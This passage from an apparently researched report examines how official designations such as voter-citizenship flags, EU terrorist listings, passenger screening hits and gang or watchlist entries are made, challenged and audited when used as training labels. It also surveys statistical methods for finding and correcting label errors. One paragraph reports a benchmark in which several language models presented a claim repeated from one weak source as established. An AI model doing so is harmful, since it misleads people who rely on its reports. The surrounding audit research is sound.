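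Asking the voter for proof is reasonable when no office has the papers, because a citizen can often find her own certificate faster than an official can. It is harder to justify when the state already has a copy. Officials must also decide how to treat people who don't reply. Frank Phillips, Denton County's elections administrator, followed the state's instructions and removed everyone who had not sent proof by the deadline, though he suspected that some were citizens. A clerk in Anderson County gave people more chances to reply. Someone who does not reply may be a noncitizen, but may also have moved, lost the certificate or never opened the letter. A citizen who opens it may still hesitate to reply if she learns that USCIS refers people flagged by SAVE to DHS for possible criminal investigation.

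If Denton reported that everyone it removed was a noncitizen, it would be making the second assumption in the table above, and SAVE would appear to be 86% precise. A developer who trained a classifier on those removals would also be labeling every citizen who didn't reply a noncitizen.

Missouri told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting while the state checked SAVE's results, before those voters had any chance to reply. When reporters asked Secretary of State Denny Hoskins whether that was a problem, he called it a "good point". St. Louis's election board had followed its lawyer's advice and left its flagged voters' status unchanged.

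The Justice Department's demands in 2026 would also have put the burden on the voter. In a letter to Washington state about 405 voters, the department conceded that some "may have subsequently naturalized" (Hanson, 2026, *Trump DOJ Targets 405 Ballots. Some May Belong to U.S. Citizens*), but still asked officials to hold back all 405 ballots. Washington's secretary of state replied that many of the people were citizens, according to CBS News (*U.S. citizens included on Justice Department list of 400 alleged noncitizens*).

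Prosecutors have charged dozens of Californians with voter fraud. Election experts told KQED for *Dozens of Californians Face Voter-Fraud Charges* that the government must prove in criminal court that the defendants were noncitizens who intentionally broke election law.

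## European rulings that require reasons a court can test

A prosecutor has to prove that a defendant voted illegally, but people on watchlists and in gang databases usually have to disprove the label, often without knowing what it is based on. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has put the burden of proof on the authority when the EU freezes the assets of someone suspected of supporting terrorism. If the person goes to court, the authority must back at least one of its reasons with evidence.

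### Yassin Kadi and the five reasons

On 17 October 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. Two days later the European Commission added him to the EU's own list, which froze his assets. Kadi sued. A lower EU court held that it could not normally review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. In 2008 the CJEU overruled the lower court and annulled his listing, because the EU had not shown him the evidence or let him answer it. The judges left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

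The UN committee then released a summary of its reasons. The Commission sent this to Kadi, received his reply on 10 November 2008 and relisted him on 28 November. It had no evidence of its own and had seen nothing from the UN except the summary, so the EU's designation was a copy of the UN's. Kadi sued again and won again. In its final judgment, the CJEU's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the judges examined each reason separately:

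| What the UN committee alleged | What Kadi replied | Why it did not justify the listing |
|---|---|---|
| He directed a foundation that had links to al-Qaeda's predecessor and joined al-Qaeda in 2001 | The foundation was a charity and had stopped operating by 1998 | No evidence of the links |
| In 1992 he hired a man who was working with bin Laden | The man ran aid for refugees, and Kadi had no reason to suspect him | Too old to justify keeping Kadi on the list in 2008 |
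| A militant leader said in 1995 that the foundation had supported fighters in Bosnia | Kadi did not know the man or of any such support | No evidence that the statement was accurate |
| He part-owned a Bosnian bank where people might have planned an attack | Auditors' reports did not suggest that the bank supported terrorism | No evidence of the planning |
| His companies in Albania passed money to extremists | He denied it | Too vague, with no companies, dates or names |

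The judges accepted that a listing can be based on suspicion, so the authority did not have to prove that Kadi supported terrorism. They even accepted the wording "may have" in the allegation about the bank. But the authority had to be able to show facts that supported the suspicion. One specific and substantiated reason would have been enough to keep Kadi on the list, even if the other four had failed.

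This is a stricter test than the one the CalGang auditors used. The auditors passed a criterion if a document matched the database entry, whereas a court following *Kadi* must also decide how reliable the document is. The judges also considered the age of the information, and thought the hiring in 1992 might have justified listing Kadi in 2002 but not keeping him on the list six years later.

The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed against Kadi's second victory, with support from 13 other member states. The Council argued that judges were taking over the Security Council's role and endangering the uniform application of its sanctions. Uneven application is a real problem, because a suspect whose assets are frozen in most of the world can move money through the remaining places. The CJEU ruled that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry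 out a UN decision, and that the UN's own procedure still did not give listed people effective judicial protection.

The law treats an annulled listing as if it had never existed, while a removal may mean only that the listing is no longer justified. A developer with an old copy of the EU list would therefore need to correct Kadi's label for every year the annulment covers, not just add an end date.

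### Evidence that the listed person cannot see

An EU authority can't withhold evidence from the judges on the ground that it is secret. If it refuses to produce the evidence, the judges decide the case without it. If it produces the evidence but wants to keep it from the listed person, the judges first decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, the authority must either disclose the evidence to that person or lose the use of it.

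When the secrecy is justified, the judges can require the authority to give the person a summary of the evidence. They must also consider whether the evidence is less convincing because he could not respond to it. Suppose a secret report places a man at a meeting in Sarajevo on a certain day. He might have a passport stamp showing he was in Jeddah that day, but he cannot know that he needs to produce it. A judge should therefore give the report less weight.

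American judges also read the secret material in Saad bin Khalid's case, but they asked only whether a reasonable person might accept the record as sufficient. The European rule is stricter in principle, but *Kadi* does not show how well it works because the Commission had no secret evidence to produce.

### The UN Ombudsperson's record

An EU court cannot remove anyone from the UN's list. A listed person can apply instead to the Ombudsperson, an office the Security Council created in 2009. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the applicant and reports to the committee, which decides. The committee removed Kadi from the list through this process in October 2012, nine months before his final victory in court.

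The United Nations (2024) reported that it had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests (70%) and refusing 31. The successful requests removed 66 people and 28 organisations. By 28 March 2025, the office had accepted 112 requests, and two cases were pending (United Nations, 2025).

Applicants have become less successful. The United Nations (2019) reported 57 requests granted and 17 refused by February 2019, a success rate of 77%. Subtracting those from the 2024 totals leaves 14 granted and 14 refused since then, a rate of 50%. Chance alone would not usually produce a drop this large with these numbers. People with the strongest cases may have applied first, or the office may have become stricter.

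Like the American redress figures, these figures do not measure the error rate for the whole list, and a removal does not prove that the original listing was wrong.

### Screening every air passenger

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking details to a passenger information unit in each country. A computer compares the details with databases and "pre-determined criteria", rules meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must review each match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the system. The CJEU (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

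The judges cited a Commission document showing that officials had rejected "at least five out of six" of the people the computer identified in 2018 and 2019. The computer's precision, measured against the officials' judgement, was therefore at most about 17%. Its real precision could be lower, because an official who confirms a match decides only that the person may need further examination, not that he has committed a crime. The figure also combines the database checks with the criteria, so it does not show how well either worked alone. Nobody checks booking details when a passenger enters them, which probably explains some of the errors.

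*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, an article by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), calls the error rate "ample evidence" that the method is unsuitable. The CJEU disagreed, because the system had identified some passengers who posed a risk. A first screening with low precision can still be useful if a careful official removes the errors before they affect passengers. The judges recognised that the system then depends on the quality of that review, and they required countries to give reviewers clear and objective criteria and to keep records of the reviews. A unit may not pass on a match unless the review leaves grounds for reasonable suspicion.

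The CJEU also restricted which labels the computer can use. The directive allowed comparison with "relevant databases", which could have included files that intelligence agencies kept for other purposes. The court limited this to databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have issued an alert for. Officials must have objective and non-discriminatory grounds for entering people in these databases, and the units may use the databases only against terrorism and serious crime with some link to air travel.

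EDRi doubts that any police database can meet the non-discrimination condition, because discriminatory policing affects so much of what goes into one. The judges did not audit a database, so the ruling gives no evidence either way. It does give a passenger's lawyer a legal basis for asking how people got into the database.

### Criteria that a machine rewrites

Because the criteria must be "pre-determined", the CJEU ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The court added that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the official's review could become pointless and the passenger might be unable to challenge the result.

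It is less clear whether a country could train a classifier on past cases, stop it from learning further and have officials approve it. Such a classifier would not change its own criteria, but if it were a random forest like SKYNET's, the judges' concern about opacity would still apply.

Officials can still learn from experience, and they must review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives. The criteria must also include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour. If officials revise the criteria to match what earlier reviewers confirmed, the reviewers' judgements become the labels, which could create a feedback loop without any machine learning.

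A passenger affected by a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authority does not have to show him the criteria themselves at that stage. Once he sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake. In terrorism cases, that exception could cover much of what he needs.

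### Separating facts from assessments

The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and prosecutors, deals with labels more directly. Article 7 of *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires countries to distinguish data based on facts from data based on personal assessments, "as far as possible". When one authority sends data to another, it must, again as far as possible, include information that lets the recipient judge how accurate, reliable and current the data are. If it later finds that the data were wrong, it must tell the recipient. That duty addresses the problem Judge Alsup described in Rahinah Ibrahim's case, in which a record is corrected but copies of it still contain the error.

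An officer's note that he saw a man in a certain garage on 3 May records a fact, while "he is a gang member" is an assessment. "He was with a gang member" mixes the two, because it combines what the officer saw with an earlier judgement about the other man. The academic article *The Law Enforcement Directive* treats the line between facts and opinions as one of the unresolved conceptual problems in the law it is named after.

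In 2025 the European Commission sent the EU's national data protection authorities a questionnaire about the directive. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, summarised their replies (EDPB, 2026). One authority answered that the law gives no clear method for separating facts from assessments. It added that many police systems keep suspects, victims and witnesses in a single file, though the directive also requires police to distinguish between them. A developer who used everyone in such a file as a positive example would train a classifier to treat victims as suspects.

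### Grading the source and the information

Police intelligence units have a more precise method. The 2016 regulation that governs Europol, the EU's police agency, requires two separate grades. The country that supplies a piece of information normally assigns both:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: no doubt about the source, or always reliable so far | 1: accuracy not in doubt |
| B: reliable in most cases | 2: the source knows it personally, but the official passing it on does not |
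| C: unreliable in most cases | 3: the source does not know it personally, but other recorded information corroborates it |
| X: reliability cannot be assessed | 4: the source does not know it personally, and nothing corroborates it |

The grades are separate because a single grade of "medium" would hide the difference between an honest person repeating a rumour and a liar describing what he saw. A trusted informant who passes on gossip gets A4, while a habitual liar who says he watched a man hand over a gun gets C2.

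A developer who receives only a list of suspects' names gets none of this information. With the grades, the developer could leave out people listed solely on X4 information, or check whether the classifier mostly learns to identify those people.

An official may still grade a favourite informant too generously. A 3 may also be unjustified if the corroborating record came from the same informant, perhaps through another police force. A reviewer has to trace both records to their origin to discover this.

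### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many AI systems for policing, migration and border control as high-risk. Article 10 requires their training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The developer must have procedures for handling the data's origin, how people labelled them and what they are supposed to measure. It must also look for harmful biases, especially where the system's outputs influence later inputs, as in predictive policing.

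The duty to state what the data are supposed to measure may improve labels more than the duty to avoid errors. A perfect copy of a watchlist is free of errors as a measure of who is on the list, but a developer who says it measures who is a terrorist has to explain why anyone should believe that.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an authority uses a high-risk system to help make a decision that seriously affects them. The authority must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other law restricts this. A person might learn that a risk score counted against them without learning that the classifier had been trained on a faulty list.

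The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as policing and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Law Enforcement Directive does not cover national security activities. A European version of SKYNET or Lavender would therefore fall outside both. A terrorism database is harder to classify, because police and intelligence agencies may both use it. In its questionnaire, the Commission asked whether data protection authorities had ever questioned a police or justice body's claim that its work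 fell outside EU law. According to the EDPB, 23 of 27 had not.

### Whether the rights work in practice

Critics object that these rights mean little to people who cannot find out what the police hold about them. *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, May 2026) found that Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia all restricted people's rights too broadly. Some of the national laws closed off whole categories of data with no review of individual cases. European Digital Rights commissioned the study, and most of the research dates from 2023 and 2024, so some rules may have changed.

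The regulators' answers support part of this criticism. According to the EDPB, authorities in 21 of the 27 countries said that access to data and correction of errors were among the most common subjects of complaint. Seventeen said they had too few staff or other resources for this work, and 11 had no power to impose fines. Authorities can also order a police force or other body to limit or stop its use of data. Across 26 countries, they reported only 18 such orders between January 2022 and August 2025, although a few figures are missing. Belgium accounted for 11 of them, and none of the 18 concerned the Schengen Information System, through which European countries share alerts about people.

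Regulators may issue few orders because police forces usually comply without them. One regulator said it had not needed its powers when authorities changed their behaviour after a warning, and 24 of the 27 regulators considered their corrective powers effective. But a regulator without the staff to inspect police databases would also issue few orders. A regulator with enough time can act against such a database, as the UK regulator did when it issued a notice against London's Gangs Matrix after a year-long investigation.

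In Belgium, people cannot see their police data directly and must ask the regulator to check the data for them. The regulator can reply only that the "necessary verifications have been carried out", so people learn no more than American travellers did from the letters they used to receive. The EDPB says a 2023 CJEU judgment made clear that Belgium should allow direct access. But in 2025 the Brussels Court of Appeal ruled that only the Belgian parliament could change the system.

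Campaigners have had more success challenging whole programmes. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues describe how the French group La Quadrature du Net stopped the Paris police from filming protests with drones in 2020, because no law allowed it. In Greece, Homo Digitalis successfully challenged a plan to give police handheld facial recognition devices, because the ministry had skipped the required consultation and impact assessment. Neither group had to show that the police had wrongly labelled anyone, which individuals can rarely do without seeing their files.

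## What a label audit can and cannot detect

An auditor who can see the files behind a set of labels has to decide how many to read. Some software is meant to find wrong labels without anyone reading the files. One public dataset is a good test of such software because people have checked every label in it by hand.

### Two years of reading

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages used to test programs that sort documents into 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and budget. The pages come from an archive of some seven million documents that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach's audit found about one label in ten wrong. They had seven undergraduate volunteers inspect all 400,000 pages over roughly two years. A volunteer took 1,000 pages from one category and marked "yes", "no" or "unsure" for whether each page met that category's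 written criteria. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers.

The auditors had to write those criteria themselves because the dataset's makers had never published definitions. Nobody had recorded who assigned the labels either, though the evidence points to staff at the library that hosted the archive. Some of the auditors' rules settle questions that the pages leave open, so the error count depends partly on the auditors' choices. For example, scanned cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". They were more common under "budget", so the auditors ruled that cheques belong there and counted every cheque labelled "invoice" as an error.

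About half of the wrong labels were on pages that fit none of the 16 categories, so no correct label was available. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Many pages with the same wrong label also belonged in the same other category. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the auditors moved to another category, 84% were memos, and 87% of the "invoices" they moved were budgets.

An overseer would probably not need to read everything. An earlier sample of 16,000 pages gave an error rate less than one percentage point below the full review's figure for the same part of the dataset.

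### How confident learning looks for errors

Confident learning is a popular way of finding wrong labels by computer. It works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on some of the labelled pages, and have it estimate the probability of each category for pages it has not seen.
2. For each category, take the pages that carry its label and average the probability the classifier gives to that category. This average is the category's threshold.
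3. Find the likeliest category that reaches its threshold on each page. If it differs from the page's label, count the label as probably wrong.

Suppose a clerk sorts 100 letters and 100 memos and mislabels ten of each at random. The classifier can tell letters from memos but cannot predict the clerk's mistakes, so it gives every memo a 90% chance of being labelled "memo" and every letter a 90% chance of being labelled "letter". The threshold for each label is 82%. The ten memos labelled "letter" exceed the "memo" threshold and the ten letters labelled "memo" exceed the "letter" threshold, so the method finds all 20 errors.

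Now suppose the clerk is careful but thinks anything on headed paper is a letter. If 20 of the 100 memos are on headed paper, the dataset again has 20 wrong labels. The classifier learns the clerk's rule and predicts "letter" for all 20 with complete confidence. Its predictions match every label, so the method finds no errors.

RVL-CDIP is closer to the second case. On its 40,000 test pages, human reviewers found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or remained unsure. Larson and Leach applied confident learning with 11 different classifiers. Depending on the classifier, it estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, and the pages it flagged included only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels the reviewers had rejected or doubted. About half of its flags were mistaken. Averaged over the classifiers, it did especially badly on letters, the category with the most errors:

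| Category | Wrong or unsure labels | Pages flagged | Share of the wrong or unsure labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 12.3% |
| Budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 40.2% |
| Specification | 3.4% | 3.5% | 36.0% |
| Résumé | 1.5% | 1.6% | 32.0% |

The most accurate classifier gave the lowest estimate of the label error rate and found the fewest errors. An agency that switched to a more accurate classifier might therefore see its estimated error rate fall even though its labels were no better.

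Some pages in the dataset consist only of a notice that the image is not available online. The test set has 54 of these pages, 43 of them labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 pages, including the 11 with other labels. Such a classifier therefore gives an audit method no evidence that the 43 "advertisement" labels are wrong.

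### Common errors and errors with a pattern

Larson and Leach say the automated methods failed because they assume errors are rare, while those in RVL-CDIP are frequent and systematic. Other experiments suggest that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran confident learning on 11 sets of noisy image labels, in some of which more than half the labels were wrong. On average, the number of labels it flagged was 93% of the number that were wrong, and 85% of the flagged labels were in fact wrong. But when they relabeled 40% of the images in each category of one dataset as a similar category, only 56% of the flagged labels were wrong.

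Official designations can easily contain consistent errors. If officers always list gang members' brothers as members, a classifier will learn to label brothers as members, and confident learning won't flag those entries. It is better at finding a typing mistake or one officer's odd decision. An overseer can use the flags to choose which files to read first, but finding few flags isn't evidence that the labels are sound.

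Li and colleagues propose their own method, which needs no clean labels. A network trained for long enough reproduces even its wrong labels, so its confidence no longer helps to identify them. The method therefore examines which of the network's weights would change if it were trained for one more step on each example. For a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", the pattern of changes resembles neither the usual pattern for dogs nor the one for cats. If relabelling the photograph "cat" produces a better match, the method flags the photograph.

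The method used by Li and colleagues found 31% to 72% of the wrong labels in two sets of error-prone human labels, and at least 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. They present their count of errors as a lower bound because the method mostly misses confusions between similar categories. On one set, it found 28% of the errors between closely related categories and 54% of the others. Mistaking a gang member's cousin for a gang member is an error between similar categories. The method also compares each example with the average of its labelled category, so it would probably struggle if most of the labels in that category were wrong.

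The owner of the data can do the audit's calculations and send the auditor only a few numbers per example, eight if there are two categories. An outsider could then check the labels behind a secret watchlist classifier without seeing anyone's file, provided the agency did the calculations honestly.

The scores on RVL-CDIP would have been untrustworthy even if every label had been correct. More than a third of its test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. Most pages also carry an identification code from the litigation, and a classifier given only the codes sorted 69% of pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing. A classifier trained on police records could similarly learn which office opened a file, and an auditor who checked only the labels would not notice.

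### Correcting a total for known errors

An auditor who knows how often a labelling process goes wrong can correct the total with a formula. The formula uses the process's sensitivity (another name for recall) and its *specificity*, the share of people without the trait whom it leaves unlabelled. Specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate.

The people with a label are of two kinds, those who have the trait and those labelled by mistake:

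apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which takes its name from the two epidemiologists who published *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose police label 10% of the young men in a district as gang members, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. Among 10,000 men, police would label 533 of the 667 members and 467 of the 9,333 non-members, for a total of 1,000. The formula gives the number of men wrongly labeled as members but does not identify them.

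The formula's estimate also depends heavily on the specificity when the trait is rare. The invented list in the first section had 1,000 names, from a population of a million with 100 real threats. Its sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 99.907%, and the formula correctly gives 100 threats from those figures. If an auditor put the specificity at 99.95%, the formula would give 715 threats, and at 99.90% it would give none.

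*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example that is almost as delicate. Among 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The test's specificity came from a separate study of only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%. If a second person had tested positive, the corrected rate would have been below zero, meaning the specificity could not be right for the women and girls tested.

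Edwards and colleagues regard the lack of suitable error rates as perhaps the largest barrier to using the formula. The rates must also hold for the population in question. Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires knowing who really has the trait, at least for a sample.

### Two tests and no answer key

Hui and Walter showed in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* that, under some conditions, two imperfect tests given to the same people in two populations with different true rates are enough to estimate both tests' error rates and the true rate in each population.

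The reason is that the researcher has as many observations as unknowns. In each population she can count the people whom both tests flag, those whom only the first flags and those whom only the second flags. (The rest are those whom neither flags.) Two populations give six numbers. There are also six unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each test, and a true rate for each population. The equation for the people whom both tests flag, as a study of *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets it out, is:

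share flagged by both = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × true rate + (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying the two sensitivities is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. When one test misses the trait in someone who has it, the other must not be more likely to miss it too, and the same must hold for false alarms among people without the trait. The tests must also be equally accurate in both populations, which is doubtful for police labels if officers know one district much better than the other.

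A classifier trained on a list breaks the independence condition because it learns the list's mistakes. Take the police labels above, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and add a second district where 40% of young men are gang members. If the second test is a classifier that copies the list exactly, the two tests never disagree. Apart from a mirror-image solution in which both tests are always wrong, the equations then have one answer, which is that both tests are perfect:

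| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 6.7% | 40% |
| Share of young men on the list | 10% | 35% |
| Estimated true rate, if the second test is independent | 6.7% | 40% |
| Estimated true rate, if the second test copies the list | 10% | 35% |

Real classifiers copy less exactly, but partial copying does harm too. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests under 504 combinations of settings, where two of the tests tended to miss the same patients. Analysing the results as if all four tests were independent typically overstated the linked pair's sensitivity, by about 9 percentage points at the median and nearly 40 in extreme cases. It also overstated the other two tests' false alarm rates.

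The standard checks for such links picked out the linked pair in only 10% to 12% of the simulated datasets and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in about 50% to 65%. If an overseer used this analysis to compare a watchlist, a classifier trained on it and two separate investigations, they could well conclude that the list and the classifier were sound and that the investigations had gone wrong.

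Another simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. The last row of the table shows that this advantage disappears when the second test is an exact copy of the first, because the estimated rates are then just the shares on the list.

### Which files to read, and when to stop

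Without such a second source, someone has to check a sample of labels by hand. Suppose an agency reviews files one at a time and stops as soon as the estimated error rate falls below 5%. The estimate drifts up and down by chance, so stopping when it is low makes the labels look more accurate than they are, and an ordinary confidence interval will contain the true error rate less often than its stated confidence level.

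In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) introduce an audit called ATLAS that avoids this problem. ATLAS divides the records into groups and uses the reviews so far to predict how an expert would correct each group. It then samples more often from groups that are large or hard to predict, and weights each result to correct for the uneven sampling. As the reviews come in, it tallies the evidence against every possible error rate and rules out a rate once the evidence against it is strong enough. At the confidence level Lin and colleagues used, there is at least a 95.5% chance that the true rate stays within the remaining range throughout, however long the audit runs. This guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, though the audit then takes longer.

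In a test on 33,403 labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya, the ATLAS method typically needed 603 expert reviews to establish the labels' error rate to within two percentage points. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed 4,021 reviews, and a standard formula for a sample size fixed in advance gave 4,154.

ATLAS can also focus on the errors that matter most. The Kenyan labels feed into a biodiversity score that can determine payments to landowners, and labelling a cow as a lion inflates the score far more than confusing two common species. Before correction, the score was 65% too high. An auditor of a watchlist could similarly give a wrong No Fly entry more weight than a wrong entry on a milder sub-list.

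The guarantee covers only sampling error, because Lin and colleagues treat the expert's answer as the truth. That is reasonable for a clear photograph of a cow. But when an expert rereads a suspect's file, the same false report that misled the official who listed the suspect may also mislead the expert, and ATLAS will then give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Auditors tend to sample only people who have the label, as Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did when they checked several hundred people Lavender had marked. Such a sample measures precision but not recall. Medicine has long had the same problem. Walter noted in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* that testers usually apply the confirming procedure only to people who have tested positive.

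*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how much an audit can miss if it checks only the items a model flagged. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. About 95% of those it labelled remote were remote, so an audit of only those advertisements would have found few errors. But the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught, because it tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long advertisement, and better-paid jobs have longer advertisements. The errors therefore distorted the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs, and labelling more advertisements would not have corrected it.

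Farahat proposes sampling both flagged and unflagged records, grouping them by how likely the label is, and having two readers apply a written rule without seeing the salary. Hiding the salary may matter, because when one person could see it, the answers varied with pay about three times as steeply as in a blind reading, though Farahat calls this suggestive rather than conclusive. A reviewer of gang or watchlist files could likewise work without knowing who is listed.

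The employers' answers, which were the reference at first, were also unreliable. In 86% of cases where the model seemed to have wrongly labelled a job as remote, the advertisement showed that the model was right.

Finding omissions by reading unflagged records takes much more work when the trait is rare. In the group of advertisements where remote jobs were scarcest, 1.2% of the unflagged ones, or about one in 80, were remote according to the employer. In the invented population of a million, the list omits 30 real threats, and an auditor reading unlisted people's files at random would expect to open 33,300 before reaching one. Auditors can find omissions that rare only by looking where they are likely, as the 2009 watchlist auditors did in the FBI's investigation files.

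### Whether the evidence for a label exists

The simplest way to check a label is to compare it with the document it came from, as the CalGang auditors did. A computer can do part of this if each label is stored with a quotation that supports it. *What the Window Does Not Contain* reports a search of the source filings for all 470 quotations in its venture-financing benchmark: 416 were present, 5 were absent and 49 could not be checked. If the only options had been "pass" and "fail", the failure rate would have been 1% with the 49 counted as passes, or 11% with them counted as failures. An audit of security files would probably have many uncheckable labels, and should report them separately.

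Some labels can't be checked by quoting a sentence from the source document. For 17 items in the benchmark, the annotator calculated the answer, a percentage, from figures in the filing. An auditor has to redo the calculation to check such a label, as with a points total on the Alien Enemies Act form.

Even when every quotation is accurate, several documents that say the same thing may all rely on one source. An agency that used a language model to review its files would have to guard against the model mistaking this repetition for independent confirmation. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models sets of web pages that repeated a made-up claim, with every page in a set relying on the same weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven models presented the claim as established in between 29% and 96% of the 100 cases, and the other five in 5% or fewer. The worst performer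 still made the mistake in 22 of 30 cases when given a map of which page cited which, and stopped only when told explicitly what the map implied. An agency could have a person or a more reliable model trace the sources first and give the reviewing model the conclusion.

"Provenance" can also refer to the history of a whole dataset, not just the evidence for one label. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere, audited more than 1,800 text datasets used to train AI models. According to MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence*, the group recorded where each dataset came from, who created it, what licence it had and how people had used it since. More than 70% of the licence information was missing from the collections the group examined, and error rates in the licence categories exceeded 50%. The group reduced the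 share of datasets with no specified licence to 30%, and built a tool that summarises each dataset's history.

Dataset provenance helps a developer decide whether a dataset is lawful to use and suits the purpose. An agency could fully document a watchlist's provenance by naming the office that keeps the list, the date of the extract and the rules for sharing it, without explaining why a particular man is on the list. Similarly, users of RVL-CDIP know which archive the pages came from and which lawsuits made them public, but the dataset doesn't record who labeled a given memo a letter, or why.

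## What the cases share and what an overseer could require

Mislabelling a tobacco company's memo as a letter does little harm. When the label is an official designation, a mistake can make someone miss a flight or lose their visa, vote or life, and their chance of correcting it depends largely on who controls the label.

| Labels | Who assigns them | Standard | Independent evidence? | Who outside has checked? | Is the person told? | Who can order a correction? |
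|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorist watchlist | FBI and other agencies nominate, screening centre decides | Mostly reasonable suspicion | Rarely | Inspector General, GAO | Almost never | Screening centre, or a court |
| No Fly List | Screening centre | Suspicion plus a specific threat | Rarely | Inspector General, on a small scale | US citizens and residents, if they ask after being refused boarding | Screening centre, head of TSA, or an appeals court |
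| SKYNET's couriers | Not recorded | Not recorded | Unknown | Nobody known | No | Nobody known |
| Lavender's militants | Israeli military intelligence | Disputed | Unknown | Nobody known | No | No known procedure |
| CalGang | Local police | Usually two of ten criteria | Sometimes | State Auditor | Yes, by law | Police, or a court |
| Tren de Aragua members | Immigration officers | Usually eight points | Sometimes | No published audit | Yes, without reasons | A judge, through habeas corpus |
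| Oakland drug crime | Police | An incident on record | Partly, from a health survey | Academic researchers | The label is for a place | Police |
| SAVE's suspected noncitizens | Federal databases | Latest record found | Usually | Counties, journalists, plaintiffs' experts | Often, by letter | The office holding the record |
| EU asset freezes | EU, often copying the UN | Suspicion backed by facts | Sometimes | EU courts, one case at a time | Yes, with reasons | EU courts |

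The most important differences between the cases are whether anyone can check the label against independent evidence and whether anyone outside the labelling body is allowed to. Citizenship labels met both conditions, so experts found wrongly flagged Californians within a day of receiving the list. Inspectors could read the FBI's watchlist files but had no independent evidence of who was a threat, so they checked whether the bureau had followed its rules. For Lavender, captured documents might settle whether some men belonged to Hamas's military wing, but no outsider can compare those documents with the database.

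A legislature can give outsiders access to a label, but access doesn't help them verify a label that can't be checked. An agency can sometimes replace such a label with one they can check. For example, nobody can verify "will carry out an attack", but an outsider could check "attended this training camp in 2012" against witness accounts and perhaps travel records.

### Seven requirements

An overseer could require the following before trusting a classifier built on official designations.

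1. A written definition of the label, with the standard of proof and the date it took effect. One source said Lavender's developers used "Hamas operative" loosely enough to cover civil defence workers. The date would also let a developer separate older watchlist entries from those made after the US added cartel members.
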